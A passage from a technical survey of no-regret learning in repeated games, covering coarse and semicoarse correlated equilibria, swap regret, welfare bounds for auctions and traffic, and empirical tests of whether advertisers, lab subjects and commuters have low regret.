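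Now suppose that both players choose action 1 in odd rounds and action 3 in even rounds. Each earns 1 in odd rounds and 3 in even rounds, an average of 2. Always playing action 1 or always playing action 2 would have averaged 1.5, and always playing action 3 would have averaged 0.5, so each player's regret is −0.5. The record is a CCE, although both players choose action 3, which is strictly dominated, in half of all rounds and could continue to do so forever.

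External regret compares the player's record only with playing one action in every round, so it does not reflect the mistake. Playing 2 instead of 3 would gain 1 in every even round, but always playing 2 would also lose 2 in every odd round. Swap regret allows the replacement in the even rounds alone, so it is 0.5 per round.

The players could use action 3 even more. If they play (3,3) in a fraction $w$ of rounds and (1,1) in the rest, each earns $1+2w$. A player who always played 1 would earn $1+w$, and one who always played 2 would earn $-1+5w$. The record is a CCE for every $w$ up to 2/3, where regret is zero and each player earns 7/3. So low regret alone doesn't determine whether each player earns 1 or more than twice as much.

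*No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) shows that a CCE can even consist entirely of strictly dominated actions. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they both choose A or both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Each action also has a copy that counts as the same choice but earns the player $\epsilon$ less, so the copies are strictly dominated. If the players both play the copy of A in half the rounds and both play the copy of B in the other half, each earns $1-\epsilon$. Any fixed action would match only half the time and earn at most 1/2, so this is a CCE for $\epsilon$ up to 1/2.

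*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) makes the opposite claim, in a lemma stating that every dominance-solvable game has only one CCE, its Nash equilibrium. The paper argues that a player who keeps using a dominated action must build up regret, because some fixed action would have done better. This is true with two actions per player, where low external regret implies low swap regret. It fails in the three-action game, because the action that beats action 3 in the even rounds does badly in the odd ones. The bound for a player with a strictly dominant action is unaffected, and *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) proves a version of it for games with very large populations.

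Low regret does not fully determine play in zero-sum games either. In rock-paper-scissors, it determines how often each player uses each action on average, but not how the two players' choices are correlated. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes two learners who always make the same choice, cycling evenly through rock, paper and scissors. Each earns 0, as in the Nash equilibrium, and has zero external regret, so neither would detect a problem by monitoring its regret. Yet either could win every round by playing paper whenever it would have played rock, scissors in place of paper, and rock in place of scissors.

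### Every CCE is a possible outcome

Low regret alone does not rule out real algorithms producing such records. For every CCE of every game, there are no-regret algorithms whose joint play converges to it. This is part of an equivalence between no-regret dynamics and CCEs that Monnot and Piliouras established, and Kolumbus and Nisan give a short proof of this part.

The proof constructs the algorithms from a repeating cycle of rounds in which each combination of actions appears as often as the CCE requires. Each agent plays its part in the cycle until another agent departs from it, then switches permanently to a standard no-regret algorithm. In the three-action game, the cycle for the first example produces the sequence "1, 3, 1, 3, ...".

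Such an agent has low regret against any opponent. While everyone follows the schedule, the record of play matches the CCE at the end of each cycle, so regret at that point is zero or negative. An unfinished cycle can add some regret, but its effect on the average vanishes over time. After a departure, the standard algorithm guarantees low regret. Total regret is at most the sum of the regrets before and after the departure, because no single action can do better over the whole run than the best action for each part.

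When a game has at least two CCEs, the record need not converge, because the agents can alternate between two schedules and make each phase much longer than the last. In the three-action game, for example, they could alternate between playing (1,1) every round and following the schedule with $w=2/3$, with each phase ten times as long as the one before. The average payoff would then swing between about 1.1 and 2.2 forever. Regret would stay low throughout, since any mixture of two CCEs is itself a CCE.

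Comparing learners with a more demanding benchmark does not necessarily narrow the prediction. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lets the benchmark change its action from time to time, provided that the changes become rare relative to the number of rounds. When the stage game stays the same, the possible long-run distributions are still exactly the CCEs. In the three-action game, for example, if the players spent a million rounds at (1,1) and then a million at (3,3), the benchmark could beat them by playing 1 and then switching to 2. But the players can produce the same frequencies by alternating between (1,1) and (3,3) every round, which is too fast for the benchmark to follow.

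The schedules are contrived, and nobody would expect two independently designed bidding agents to share one, so the theorem does not make strange CCEs likely. But ruling them out requires assuming more about the learners than low regret.

### Swap regret

The most direct assumption is low swap regret. *Uncoupled Bandit Learning towards Rationalizability* (2021) proves that every finite dominance-solvable game has only one correlated equilibrium, so players with vanishing swap regret must approach it.

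The argument for the three-action game has two steps and gives numerical results. Suppose each player has swap regret of at most $r$, and let $f_2$ and $f_3$ be the fractions of rounds in which a player uses actions 2 and 3.

1. Replacing every 3 with 2 gains at least 1 each time, so $f_3\le r$ for both players.
2. Replacing every 2 with 1 gains at least 1 each time, unless the other player chose 3, in which case it loses 2. The other player chooses 3 in at most a fraction $r$ of rounds, so a player who makes both replacements gains at least $f_3+f_2-3r$. This gain cannot exceed $r$, so $f_2+f_3\le 4r$.

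The players therefore play (1,1) in at least a fraction $1-8r$ of rounds, or 92 per cent if $r=0.01$.

Play can still be erratic from moment to moment when swap regret is low. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, construct games with six players, each with two actions, and study the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. From certain symmetric starting points, play is chaotic even though swap regret vanishes at a rate of $1/n$ and each player's average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium. Slightly asymmetric starting points lead to various cycles instead.

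### Learners that follow past payoffs

Many common algorithms do not guarantee low swap regret, but they have other properties that rule out some CCEs. One is that they almost never choose an action with a clearly worse record than another. Earlier work on sellers who face learning buyers made this precise, and Kolumbus and Nisan use the same definition in their study of auctions. Let $\sigma_a$ be the total payoff that action $a$ would have earned so far in a run of $n$ rounds. An algorithm is mean-based if there is a number $\gamma(n)$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows, such that

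$$\sigma_a<\sigma_b-\gamma(n)\,n\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[\text{play } a]\le\gamma(n).$$

Multiplicative weights is mean-based when its learning rate is fixed to suit the number of rounds. With three actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, the usual learning rate is about 0.0105. An action whose total payoff is 1,000 below the leading action's then has about 0.00003 times the leading action's weight. An agent that follows the "1, 3, 1, 3" schedule is not mean-based, because it keeps playing action 3 even though that action falls behind actions 1 and 2 by an average of 1 per round.

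Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if the play of two mean-based no-regret learners converges to a distribution, that distribution must be a co-undominated CCE. This is a CCE in which no action that a player uses is weakly dominated against the actions that the other player uses, meaning that no alternative does at least as well against all of those actions and strictly better against at least one.

Suppose, for contradiction, that a player keeps using action $a$, although $b$ never gives a lower payoff against the opponent's actions and gives $\delta$ more against one that the opponent uses in a fraction $q$ of rounds. Once the record is close to its limit, the total payoff from always playing $b$ grows faster than the total from always playing $a$ by about $q\delta$ per round, so a mean-based learner soon almost stops playing $a$. The frequency of $a$ then falls to zero, which contradicts the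 assumption.

The lemma rules out the strange CCEs of the three-action game. Neither player can keep using action 3, because action 2 does better against every opposing action. Once action 3 is gone, neither can keep using action 2. But the lemma applies only if the record converges. It also does not rule out the rock-paper-scissors learners who always tie, because each action is the best reply to something the opponent plays.

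In two-player dominance-solvable games, Viossat and Zapechelnyuk do not need to assume convergence. They study learners who choose only actions with positive regret, such as the algorithm that Jafari and colleagues ran on Shapley's game. If a learner's largest regret is $\epsilon$, any action with positive regret is within $\epsilon$ of the best reply to the opponent's average play. In the three-action game, action 3 is always at least 1 worse than action 2, so a learner whose largest regret has fallen below 1 does not choose it. The learner then stops choosing action 2 for the same reason, once action 3 makes up a small enough share of the opponent's past play. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's method also covers multiplicative weights.

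### Learners that follow the gradient

Another common algorithm is projected gradient ascent. The learner adds a small multiple of each action's latest payoff to that action's probability, then moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities. It has low external regret, but it is not mean-based, as Ahunbay and Bichler (2025), in *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games*, point out. Nor is multiplicative weights when its learning rate falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$. They ask which outcomes gradient learners can reach, and define a semicoarse correlated equilibrium as a distribution in which no player gains from either of two kinds of change:

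- The player picks a set of actions and, whenever it would have played one of them, plays a random action from outside the set.
- The player arranges some actions in a cycle and replaces each one with one of its two neighbours, chosen by a coin toss.

If the set in the first kind of change contains all actions but one, the player switches to the remaining action in every round, so every semicoarse equilibrium is a CCE. A cycle of two actions exchanges them. In the three-action game, exchanging actions 2 and 3 gains 1 in each even round of the alternating record, or 0.5 per round on average, so that record is not semicoarse. Every correlated equilibrium is semicoarse, because swap regret tests more changes. The paper reverses this inclusion when it describes semicoarse equilibria as a subset of correlated equilibria.

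A short calculation shows why gradient learners cannot keep losing out by failing to exchange two actions. Let $x_2$ and $x_3$ be a learner's probabilities of playing them, and $u_2$ and $u_3$ their current payoffs. Exchanging the two probabilities would gain $-(x_2-x_3)(u_2-u_3)$. With very small steps, and as long as all probabilities stay positive, gradient ascent changes $x_2-x_3$ at the rate $u_2-u_3$. The gain is therefore the rate of change of

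$$-\tfrac12\,(x_2-x_3)^2,$$

which always lies between −1/2 and 0. However long play continues, the total gain that the learner has missed is at most 1/2, so the average goes to zero. A one-way replacement, such as 2 for 3, does not correspond to a bounded function in this way. Ahunbay and Bichler prove that their list cannot be extended in general: for any other linear change of strategy, some game with at least three actions for two players has a cycle of gradient learning in which a player would gain from it.

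*Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria* (Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) shows that gradient descent satisfies an even larger family of conditions, stated in terms of mixed strategies. The result holds against any opponents, and players need not use the same step size.

These conditions can make predictions much sharper. Ahunbay and Bichler study price competition in which the cheapest firm serves the whole market. If at least two firms share the lowest cost and profit is a strictly concave function of price, every outcome in a semicoarse equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, with at least two of these firms pricing within one step of cost. The same holds for first-price auctions if at least three bidders share the highest value and the permitted bids are evenly spaced. With only two such bidders, the prediction depends on the spacing of the bids, whereas the set of correlated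 equilibria does not. But Piliouras and colleagues show that a semicoarse equilibrium can still give positive probability to strictly dominated actions.

### Half the best welfare in a first-price auction

Some predictions hold for every CCE, so they need no further assumption about the algorithm. The simplest is a lower bound on a player's own average payoff. In the three-action game, action 1 always gives a payoff of at least 1, so a player with regret of at most $r$ must average at least $1-r$, whatever the other player does.

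Low regret also allows predictions about the group. In an auction for one item, welfare is the winner's value for the item, which equals the bidders' total payoff plus the price the seller receives. The best possible welfare is $v$, the highest value any bidder places on the item. In a first-price auction, low regret guarantees welfare of at least about half of $v$.

Let $p$ be the winning bid in some round, and suppose the bidder with value $v$ had bid $v/2$ instead. If all its rivals bid less than $v/2$, it would have won and earned $v/2$. If some rival bid $v/2$ or more, then $p$ was at least $v/2$, and the bidder would have earned at least zero. In both cases it would have earned at least $v/2-p$.

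Let $\bar p$ be the average price, and suppose that each of the $k$ bidders has regret of at most $r$. The top bidder's average payoff is then at least $v/2-\bar p-r$. Every other bidder averages at least $-r$, because it could have bid zero throughout. Adding the payoffs and the price gives

$$\text{average welfare}\;\ge\;\Big(\frac v2-\bar p-r\Big)-(k-1)\,r+\bar p\;=\;\frac v2-kr.$$

The price cancels out of the bound because the top bidder could have won cheaply if prices are low, and the seller receives the money if they are high. When nobody bids above their value, no bidder can lose money, so only the top bidder needs low regret for the argument to hold, and the bound improves to $v/2-r$.

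A random alternative bid gives a better bound. Let the top bidder draw its bid $b$ from the density $1/(v-b)$ on the range from 0 to $(1-1/e)v$. Against a highest rival bid of $m$ within that range, it would earn on average

$$\int_m^{(1-1/e)v}(v-b)\,\frac{1}{v-b}\,db=\Big(1-\frac1e\Big)v-m.$$

A learner with low regret against every fixed bid also has low regret against any mixture of them, so the rest of the proof is unchanged. As regret vanishes, average welfare is at least 63 per cent of the best possible, provided the permitted bids are closely spaced.

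For two bidders with values of 1 and 0.1, the bound implies that the first wins at least 59 per cent of the auctions. For the advertisers with values of 1 and 0.5, it guarantees the first only 26 per cent. The bound allows the bidder with the lower value to win some auctions, and Kolumbus and Nisan note that this happens in some CCEs of the first-price auction.

### Smooth games

Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008), in *Regret minimization and the price of total anarchy*, asked how much welfare a group can lose when its members are known only to have low regret. Their measure, the price of total anarchy, modifies the older price of anarchy by comparing the best outcome with the worst outcome consistent with low regret, instead of with the worst Nash equilibrium. Roughgarden (2009), in *Intrinsic robustness of the price of anarchy*, identified a condition under which the same bound applies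 to both measures.

The condition applies to games in which players have costs. Write $c_i$ for player $i$'s cost and $C$ for the total. Piliouras and colleagues define it by comparing any outcome $s$ with any other outcome $t$. Work out what each player would pay if it alone switched from its part of $s$ to its part of $t$, and add up these payments. In a $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth game, the sum never exceeds $\lambda$ times the total cost of $t$ plus $\mu$ times the total cost of $s$:

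$$\sum_i c_i(t_i,s_{-i})\;\le\;\lambda\,C(t)+\mu\,C(s).$$

Take $t$ to be the best outcome and average over the record of play. If each of the $k$ players has regret of at most $r$, the average total cost $\bar C$ is at most the average of the left-hand side plus $kr$. Hence $\bar C\le\lambda C(t)+\mu\bar C+kr$, and when $\mu<1$,

$$\bar C\;\le\;\frac{\lambda\,C(t)+kr}{1-\mu}.$$

The proof uses only each player's regret for one fixed action, so it applies to Nash equilibria and to low-regret learners alike.

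In a standard example from road traffic, each driver on a road with $x$ users takes time $ax+b$ to travel along it, where $a$ and $b$ are not negative. Let $y$ be the number of drivers who would use the road in the outcome with the lowest total travel time. If one of these $y$ drivers switched to the road while everyone else kept their routes, that driver would find at most $x+1$ users there. The travel times from these separate switches therefore sum to at most $y(a(x+1)+b)$. Since $x$ and $y$ are whole numbers, $y(x+1)\le\frac53y^2+\frac13x^2$. Summing the resulting bounds over all roads shows that the game is $(5/3,1/3)$-smooth, so if every driver has vanishing regret, the average total travel time is, in the limit, at most 5/2 times the lowest possible total.

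In *Composable and efficient mechanisms*, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2013) developed a version for auctions. It requires the bidders' payoffs from suitable alternative bids to add up to at least a share $\lambda$ of the best welfare, minus a multiple of the seller's revenue. The argument about bidding $v/2$ is an instance with $\lambda=1/2$. They also showed that such guarantees still hold when bidders take part in many auctions at once, provided the items are not complements.

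### How informative the welfare bounds are

The bound of 5/2 for traffic is exact, but the example that attains it is fragile. Three players, numbered 0 to 2, share six roads, $u_0,u_1,u_2$ and $v_0,v_1,v_2$, and the delay on each road equals its number of users. Player $i$ can take the short route $\{u_i,v_i\}$ or the long route $\{u_{i+1},v_{i+1},v_{i+2}\}$, counting in a circle. If all take the short route, each has a delay of 2. If all take the long route, each has a delay of 5, and a player who switched alone would still have a delay of 5, so nobody has any regret. But the short route becomes strictly better for a player as soon as any other player sometimes takes theirs. Piliouras and colleagues prove that learners who follow the gradient of their payoffs move away from this equilibrium, so the bound is too pessimistic for them.

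Typical games also look better than the worst case. Monnot and Piliouras compared the best and worst CCEs with the best and worst Nash equilibria. The ratios can be unbounded in games larger than two by two, but they were small in most of the games they generated at random.

A welfare guarantee does not imply sensible individual play. Piliouras and colleagues construct smooth games, including traffic games with linear costs, in which no-regret learners choose strictly dominated actions in every round. The learners' regret still vanishes quickly, and the welfare bound still holds.

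The guarantee also depends on regret being low. The same paper studies traffic with very many small drivers and delays that rise as the $p$-th power of traffic. Low regret would keep the ratio of average to best delay to the order of $p/\ln p$. But drivers who react too strongly to the delays they experience can oscillate so widely that the ratio reaches $2^p$, which means their regret has not become small.

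Finally, adding the same constant to every cost changes these ratios but not how people play. Suppose two drivers choose between two identical roads, and each pays 0.0001 when alone and 0.01 when sharing. If both choose at random, they pay 0.00505 on average, about 50 times the best outcome. Adding a fixed charge of 0.0098 to both roads leaves each driver's incentives unchanged, but the average cost is then only 1.5 times the best. The bound of 5/2 applies to the second version but not the first, because writing the first version's cost as $ax+b$ requires a negative $b$.

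## Do people and firms behave as if they minimise regret?

Predictions derived from low regret, including the welfare guarantee for first-price auctions, apply to real bidders only if their regret is low. This is hard to check because regret depends on payoffs, which researchers often cannot observe. An auctioneer's records, for example, contain an advertiser's bids and payments but not how much a click is worth to the advertiser. Researchers have inferred these values from the bids, assigned known values to people in laboratories, and studied settings where payoffs are easier to observe, such as route choice, in which journey times can be measured.

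### Inferring a bidder's value from its bids

Economists usually infer bidders' values by assuming an equilibrium, in which each bid is a best response to the competition. They can then work backwards from a bid to the value that would make it a best response. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) assumes only that the bidder has small regret. For each possible value, its method calculates how much regret the actual bids would imply.

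The ten-round auction from the first section shows how this works. Suppose an analyst sees both sides' bids but does not know that the learner values the item at 1. Write $v$ for the unknown value. The learner won seven rounds and paid 3.3 in total, so it earned $7v-3.3$. Always bidding 0.3 would have earned $5v-1.5$, and always bidding 0.6 would have earned $10v-6$. The learner's regret per round is therefore

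$$\max(0.18-0.2v,\;\; 0.3v-0.27).$$

At $v=1$ this is 0.03, as before. An analyst who allows for regret of up to 0.03 can conclude that $v$ lies between 0.75 and 1. For a single estimate, the analyst picks 0.9, where regret is lowest, at exactly zero.

In a search auction, advertisers pay per click, so $v$ is the value of a click. Suppose the advertiser had bid $b'$ throughout. Let $\Delta P(b')$ be the change in its average number of clicks per auction, and $\Delta C(b')$ the change in its average payment. A value $v$ and a regret level $\epsilon$ fit the data if

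$$v\,\Delta P(b')\;\le\;\Delta C(b')+\epsilon\quad\text{for every } b'.$$

Higher alternative bids give an upper bound on $v$, because an advertiser with a very high value would regret not having bought more clicks. Lower alternative bids give a lower bound. Each inequality is linear in $v$ and $\epsilon$, so the pairs $(v, \epsilon)$ that satisfy all of them form a convex set, which Nekipelov and colleagues call the rationalizable set. Dropping the equilibrium assumption reduces precision only slightly. Under mild conditions on the data, the error in the estimated set shrinks at a rate of $N^{-1/3}$ in the number of sampled auctions $N$, apart from a logarithmic factor, which is about as fast as for estimates that assume equilibrium.

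### Advertisers on Bing

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from Bing. They picked nine advertising accounts from one industry that changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, because such advertisers probably use bidding software. An account has many listings, each with its own bid. For each listing, the researchers found the value per click that minimised regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

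In about 30 per cent of listings, the smallest share was almost zero or negative. In the others it ranged fairly evenly from 0 to 0.4, so a typical listing in this group earned about a fifth less than the best fixed bid would have. Bids averaged around 60 per cent of the inferred value. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that the bidders behind the high-regret listings were still learning.

These figures cannot confirm that advertisers have low regret, because the method chooses the value that makes regret look smallest. In the ten-round auction, the learner's true regret was 0.03, but the method would give a value of 0.9 and zero regret. It would give the same result, on average, for a bidder who tossed a coin to choose between bids of 0.3 and 0.6, whatever that bidder's true value, because the two bids do equally well against this rival when $v=0.9$. A perfect fit is less likely when there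 are many possible bids, but the estimated regret can never exceed the true regret.

However, the data can provide evidence against low regret. If a listing's regret is at least 30 per cent for every possible value of a click, its true regret is at least 30 per cent, provided that the value of a click stayed constant all week and the advertiser cared only about clicks and costs. Under these assumptions, the reported distribution implies that about half of all listings earned at least 10 per cent less than they would have with the best fixed bid.

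### An experiment with known values

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the value of a click, so nobody has to infer it. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2018) analysed an experiment in which 120 people acted as advertisers in 24 sessions of five players. Each session consisted of 1,500 auctions, one per second for 25 minutes, and players could change their bids at any time. They competed for five advertising slots with click rates from 2 to 38 per cent. The experimenters randomly assigned the five players values of 21, 27, 33, 39 and 45 coins per click.

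Half the sessions used the VCG payment rule and half used the generalised second-price (GSP) rule. Under each rule, the experimenters told players their values in half the sessions. In the rest, players could only work out their values from their earnings.

Bids never settled, and players changed them more and more often as the session went on, even under the VCG rule with known values, where no bid is better than one's true value. The allocations were still mostly efficient, and towards the end welfare was 80 to 90 per cent of the way from the worst possible level to the best.

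Regret fell with experience. Over the second half of the session it was 10 to 20 per cent of what the best fixed bid would have earned, depending on the payment rule and on whether players knew their values. It varied much more between players, from less than 6 per cent for those with the highest value to more than 50 per cent for those with the lowest. None of the 60 players in the GSP auctions had negative regret, so none earned more by varying their bids than they would have with the best fixed bid.

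Nisan and Noti attribute the pattern to frustration among low-value players, who end up in the worst slots when they bid sensibly and so keep overbidding in the hope of winning. Differences in education or ability cannot explain it, because the experimenters assigned the values at random. These players' regret stayed high throughout the session, so high regret on Bing need not mean that an advertiser is still learning. It may also mean that the advertiser values clicks less than its rivals do.

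The percentages exaggerate how badly the low-value players did, because those players had little to gain. If everyone had bid their true value under the VCG rule, the lowest-value player would have earned 0.42 coins per auction and the highest-value player 6.3. Nisan and Noti report that the low-value players' losses in coins were still larger than the high-value players', but by less than the percentages suggest.

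A standard algorithm would not have given these players a useful guarantee either. With 60 possible bids, the number in Nisan and Noti's calculations, and 1,500 auctions, the multiplicative-weights bound on average regret is about 10 per cent of the range of payoffs. The lowest-value player could earn up to 8 coins in an auction, so the bound is at least 0.8 coins per auction, about twice what the player would have earned by bidding truthfully.

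Nisan and Noti knew the players' true values, so they could also test how well the value with the lowest regret estimates them. For the VCG auctions, the usual equilibrium-based estimate is the player's average bid. The two methods had almost identical errors, 23.37 per cent for minimum regret and 23.38 per cent for the average bid.

For the GSP auctions, minimum regret had an error of 25.51 per cent, lower than that of two established equilibrium-based methods. The first treats a player's average bid as a best response to the distribution of the others' bids, and had an error of 28.94 per cent. The second assumes that the bids in every auction form a particular equilibrium, the one with the same prices as VCG, and had an error of 30.60 per cent. The bids fitted that equilibrium without adjustment in only 13.3 per cent of the auctions. Minimum regret's advantage was statistically significant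 at the 5 per cent level only against the second method.

All the methods did worst on low-value players. In the GSP auctions, the minimum-regret method overestimated the lowest value by 37 per cent on average. When a player bids too much, the method estimates a value that is too high and a regret that is too low. The Bing estimates have the same circularity, but here the true values are known, so we can see how large the resulting error can be.

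### Allowing for imperfect players

The minimum-regret method takes the single best-fitting value, even if many others fit nearly as well. In *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2018), Nisan and Noti assume instead that people are more likely to play in ways that give them low regret, but do not minimise it exactly. Their estimate is a weighted average of all possible values, with weights that fall exponentially as regret rises:

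$$\hat v=\frac{\sum_v v\,e^{-\lambda\,\text{Regret}(v)}}{\sum_v e^{-\lambda\,\text{Regret}(v)}}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ measures how strongly people avoid regret. When $\lambda$ is very large, the estimate is the value with the lowest regret, and when $\lambda$ is close to zero, it is the average of the values considered, regardless of how the players behaved.

Their example comes from experiments by Selten and Chmura, in which people played two-by-two games for 200 rounds. Suppose the analyst does not know the row player's payoff $x$:

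| Row player's payoff | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | $x$ | 0 |
| **Down** | 9 | 10 |

In one session, the players chose Up and Left 7 per cent of the time, Up and Right 4 per cent, Down and Left 61 per cent, and Down and Right 28 per cent. The column player therefore chose Left 68 per cent of the time. In a mixed equilibrium the row player must be indifferent between Up and Down, so $0.68x=9.32$ and $x$ is about 13.7. Among whole-number values of $x$, regret is lowest at 13, where it is 0.12.

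But regret rises much faster above the minimum at $x=13.7$ than below it. Each unit by which $x$ falls below 13.7 adds only 0.07 to regret, because the player rarely earned $x$. Each unit above 13.7 adds 0.61, because the player would then have missed out by not choosing Up. If the player makes small mistakes, a true payoff well below 13 is more plausible than one well above it. With $\lambda=3$, the weighted average is 10.2, close to the true payoff of 10.

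The method was also more accurate overall. The table gives each method's root mean square error in Nisan and Noti's comparison. Payoffs in the two-by-two games ranged from 0 to 22, and values in the auctions from 21 to 45 coins.

| Data | Equilibrium | Minimum regret | Quantal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two games, 108 sessions | 3.41 | 3.25 | 2.29 |
| VCG auctions | 6.46 | 6.26 | 4.22 |
| GSP auctions | 9.73 and 9.87 | 8.02 | 5.09 |

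Guessing 33 coins for every player, without looking at the bids, would have given an error of 8.5 in the auctions. In the GSP auctions, both equilibrium-based methods did worse than this guess, and minimum regret did only slightly better. Quantal regret did much better, though it may benefit from averaging, which pulls its estimates towards the middle of the range of values that the analyst considers. Minimum regret is more accurate than quantal regret, however, when the analyst knows that a two-by-two game is constant-sum (the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount) and uses both players' behaviour to estimate the payoffs.

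Nash equilibrium is a weak benchmark, because psychologists and economists have developed equilibrium models that allow for human biases. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) turned four of these models into estimation methods and tested them on the same two-by-two games. In one of the models, action-sampling equilibrium, each player best-responds to a small sample of the opponent's past actions. Its root mean square error in this comparison was 2.39, against 2.32 for quantal regret and 3.41 for Nash equilibrium. The other three behavioral models had errors between 2.59 and 2.82.

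All four behavioural models came within 3 of the true payoff more often than quantal regret did (82 to 85 per cent of the time, against 81 per cent), but they made more large errors. They also had an advantage, since Noti set their parameters to values that fitted behaviour in these same experiments. The results show that allowing for mistakes improves the estimates, but not that regret is the best way to describe those mistakes.

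### Learning models against equilibrium

The estimates above infer payoffs from behaviour. Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, instead tested how well different models predict behaviour when the payoffs are known. Earlier studies had disagreed, partly because researchers had picked different games. Erev and colleagues therefore drew 40 games at random from the two-by-two constant-sum games with a single equilibrium in which both players randomise. Each pair of people played one game 500 times. The researchers fitted the models to 30 of the games and tested them on the other ten, each played by nine pairs.

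They measured accuracy by a model's equivalent number of observations, which is how many other pairs one would need to watch playing a game to predict a new pair's behaviour as well as the model does. If $M$ is the model's mean squared error and $S^2$ is the variance between pairs playing the same game, this number is $S^2/(M-S^2)$.

| Model | All 500 rounds | First 100 | Last 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
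| Nash equilibrium | 0.79 | 0.74 | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.6 | 37.4 | 12.7 |
| Normalised fictitious play | 13.6 | 7.1 | 107.1 |
| Impulse balance equilibrium | 6.8 | 4.7 | 31.1 |

Reinforcement learners favour actions that gave high payoffs when they chose them. Learners using normalised fictitious play also consider the payoff the other action would have given, and they react less strongly when payoffs vary a lot. Impulse balance equilibrium, one of the behavioural models that Noti tested, involves no learning.

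Watching a single pair gave a better prediction for the whole session than the Nash equilibrium did. The equilibrium's predictions improved with experience, but even in the last 100 rounds they were less informative than watching two pairs. The ranking of the other models is less certain. The figure of 107.1, for example, comes from dividing by a difference of only about 0.0004, so a slightly larger prediction error would have made it much smaller.

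In constant-sum games, low regret brings average play close to equilibrium, in the sense that neither player could gain much by deviating. This may seem to conflict with equilibrium's poor record here, but a player can be far from the equilibrium frequencies and lose little. In one of the ten test games, player 1's chances of winning a round, in per cent, were:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
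|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 77 | 35 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 8 | 48 |

In equilibrium, player 1 chooses A 49 per cent of the time and player 2 chooses A 16 per cent. The nine pairs averaged 59 and 32 per cent. If the two players' choices were independent in each round, these averages imply that player 1 won 43 per cent of the rounds and would have won 48 per cent by always choosing A. Player 2 chose A twice as often as in equilibrium, but would have won only about 3 percentage points more by always choosing B. An analyst who knows only that regret is a few percentage points cannot predict these frequencies accurately.

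The success of the learning models shows that people respond to past payoffs, which is a weaker property than having low regret. Erev and colleagues did not choose the models for their regret guarantees, and a model without learning predicted experienced players well.

### Predicting the next bid

A search engine that plans to change its auction needs to predict how advertisers will respond, which depends on both their values and how they adjust their bids. *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (Noti and Syrgkanis, 2020) tests several models of this adjustment on two weeks of hourly data from thousands of advertisers on Bing. The paper first estimates each advertiser's value per click by quantal regret.

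Noti and Syrgkanis mainly model the advertiser as a gradient learner. After each hour, the advertiser moves its bid in the direction that would have raised its payoff in that hour, by an amount that depends on how steeply the payoff rose in that direction. They estimated the step size from each advertiser's past bids. They also tested models in which the advertiser best-responds to the previous hour or follows the leader, and machine-learning forecasts that use only past bids. Follow the leader can fail badly in general, but it has low regret when the payoff is a sufficiently curved function of the bid.

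The table shows the average percentage error in forecasting a whole series of future bids. The second column of figures shows the error when the models learned from an advertiser's bids at night and predicted its bids on days when it bid significantly more.

| Forecast | Similar conditions | Day after night |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient learner | 12.0 | 16.5 |
| Follow the leader | 23.8 | 16.8 |
| Best response to the last hour | 27.4 | 19.7 |
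| Best forecast from past bids alone | 10.4 | 19.1 |

When conditions stayed similar, the best machine-learning forecast was slightly more accurate than the gradient learner. After the change, the gradient learner was more accurate, but it was given information about click rates and costs in the new conditions, while the machine-learning forecasts used only past bids. When Noti and Syrgkanis gave a neural network the same information, its error was only slightly larger than the gradient learner's. Most of the advantage may therefore come from the information rather than the assumption about learning.

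The data support the claim that advertisers adjust their bids gradually in a profitable direction, but they do not show that advertisers have low regret. In similar conditions, follow the leader did nearly as badly as best response. Models in which bids change gradually were more accurate. Best response with a penalty for moving far from the current bid had an error of 11.8 per cent, about the same as the gradient learner.

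Noti and Syrgkanis improved the gradient learner further by assuming that advertisers also care about how visible their ads are. In their model, each advertiser has a target share of the available clicks, and its payoff depends partly on how far it is from that target. This reduced the error in similar conditions from 12.0 to 10.8 per cent and improved the forecasts for 68 per cent of advertisers. If advertisers do care about visibility, regret calculated from clicks and costs alone is wrong, and some of the apparent regret on Bing could come from advertisers pursuing a different goal.

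In theory, low regret does make some prediction possible, even if nobody knows the agent's learning rule. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2019) considers an advertiser who repeatedly chooses one of $k$ options. The options' costs are public and change over time. Their average rewards stay fixed, but only the advertiser sees the rewards. The predictor keeps a list of all the combinations of average rewards consistent with the advertiser's past choices and low regret. In each round, it predicts the option that is best for the largest part of this list.

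If the advertiser's total regret after $n$ rounds is at most $f(n)$, the total regret of the predicted choices is of order $k^4(f(n)+1)\ln n$. Here regret compares each choice with the best option at that round's costs, which is stricter than comparing it with one fixed action. The predicted choice may differ from the advertiser's, since two options can be equally good, but the predicted choices are nearly as good in the long run. This may take many rounds, because with ten options the factor $k^4$ is 10,000.

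### Commuters in Singapore

Travel time is easier to observe than the value of a click. In *Routing Games in the Wild*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) studied the morning journeys of 15,875 students in Singapore, who carried sensors that recorded their location every 13 seconds for up to four days. They grouped students who lived in the same neighbourhood, went to the same school, and left at about the same time by the same means of transport. A student's "imitation regret" on a given day is how much longer their journey took than the fastest journey in their group.

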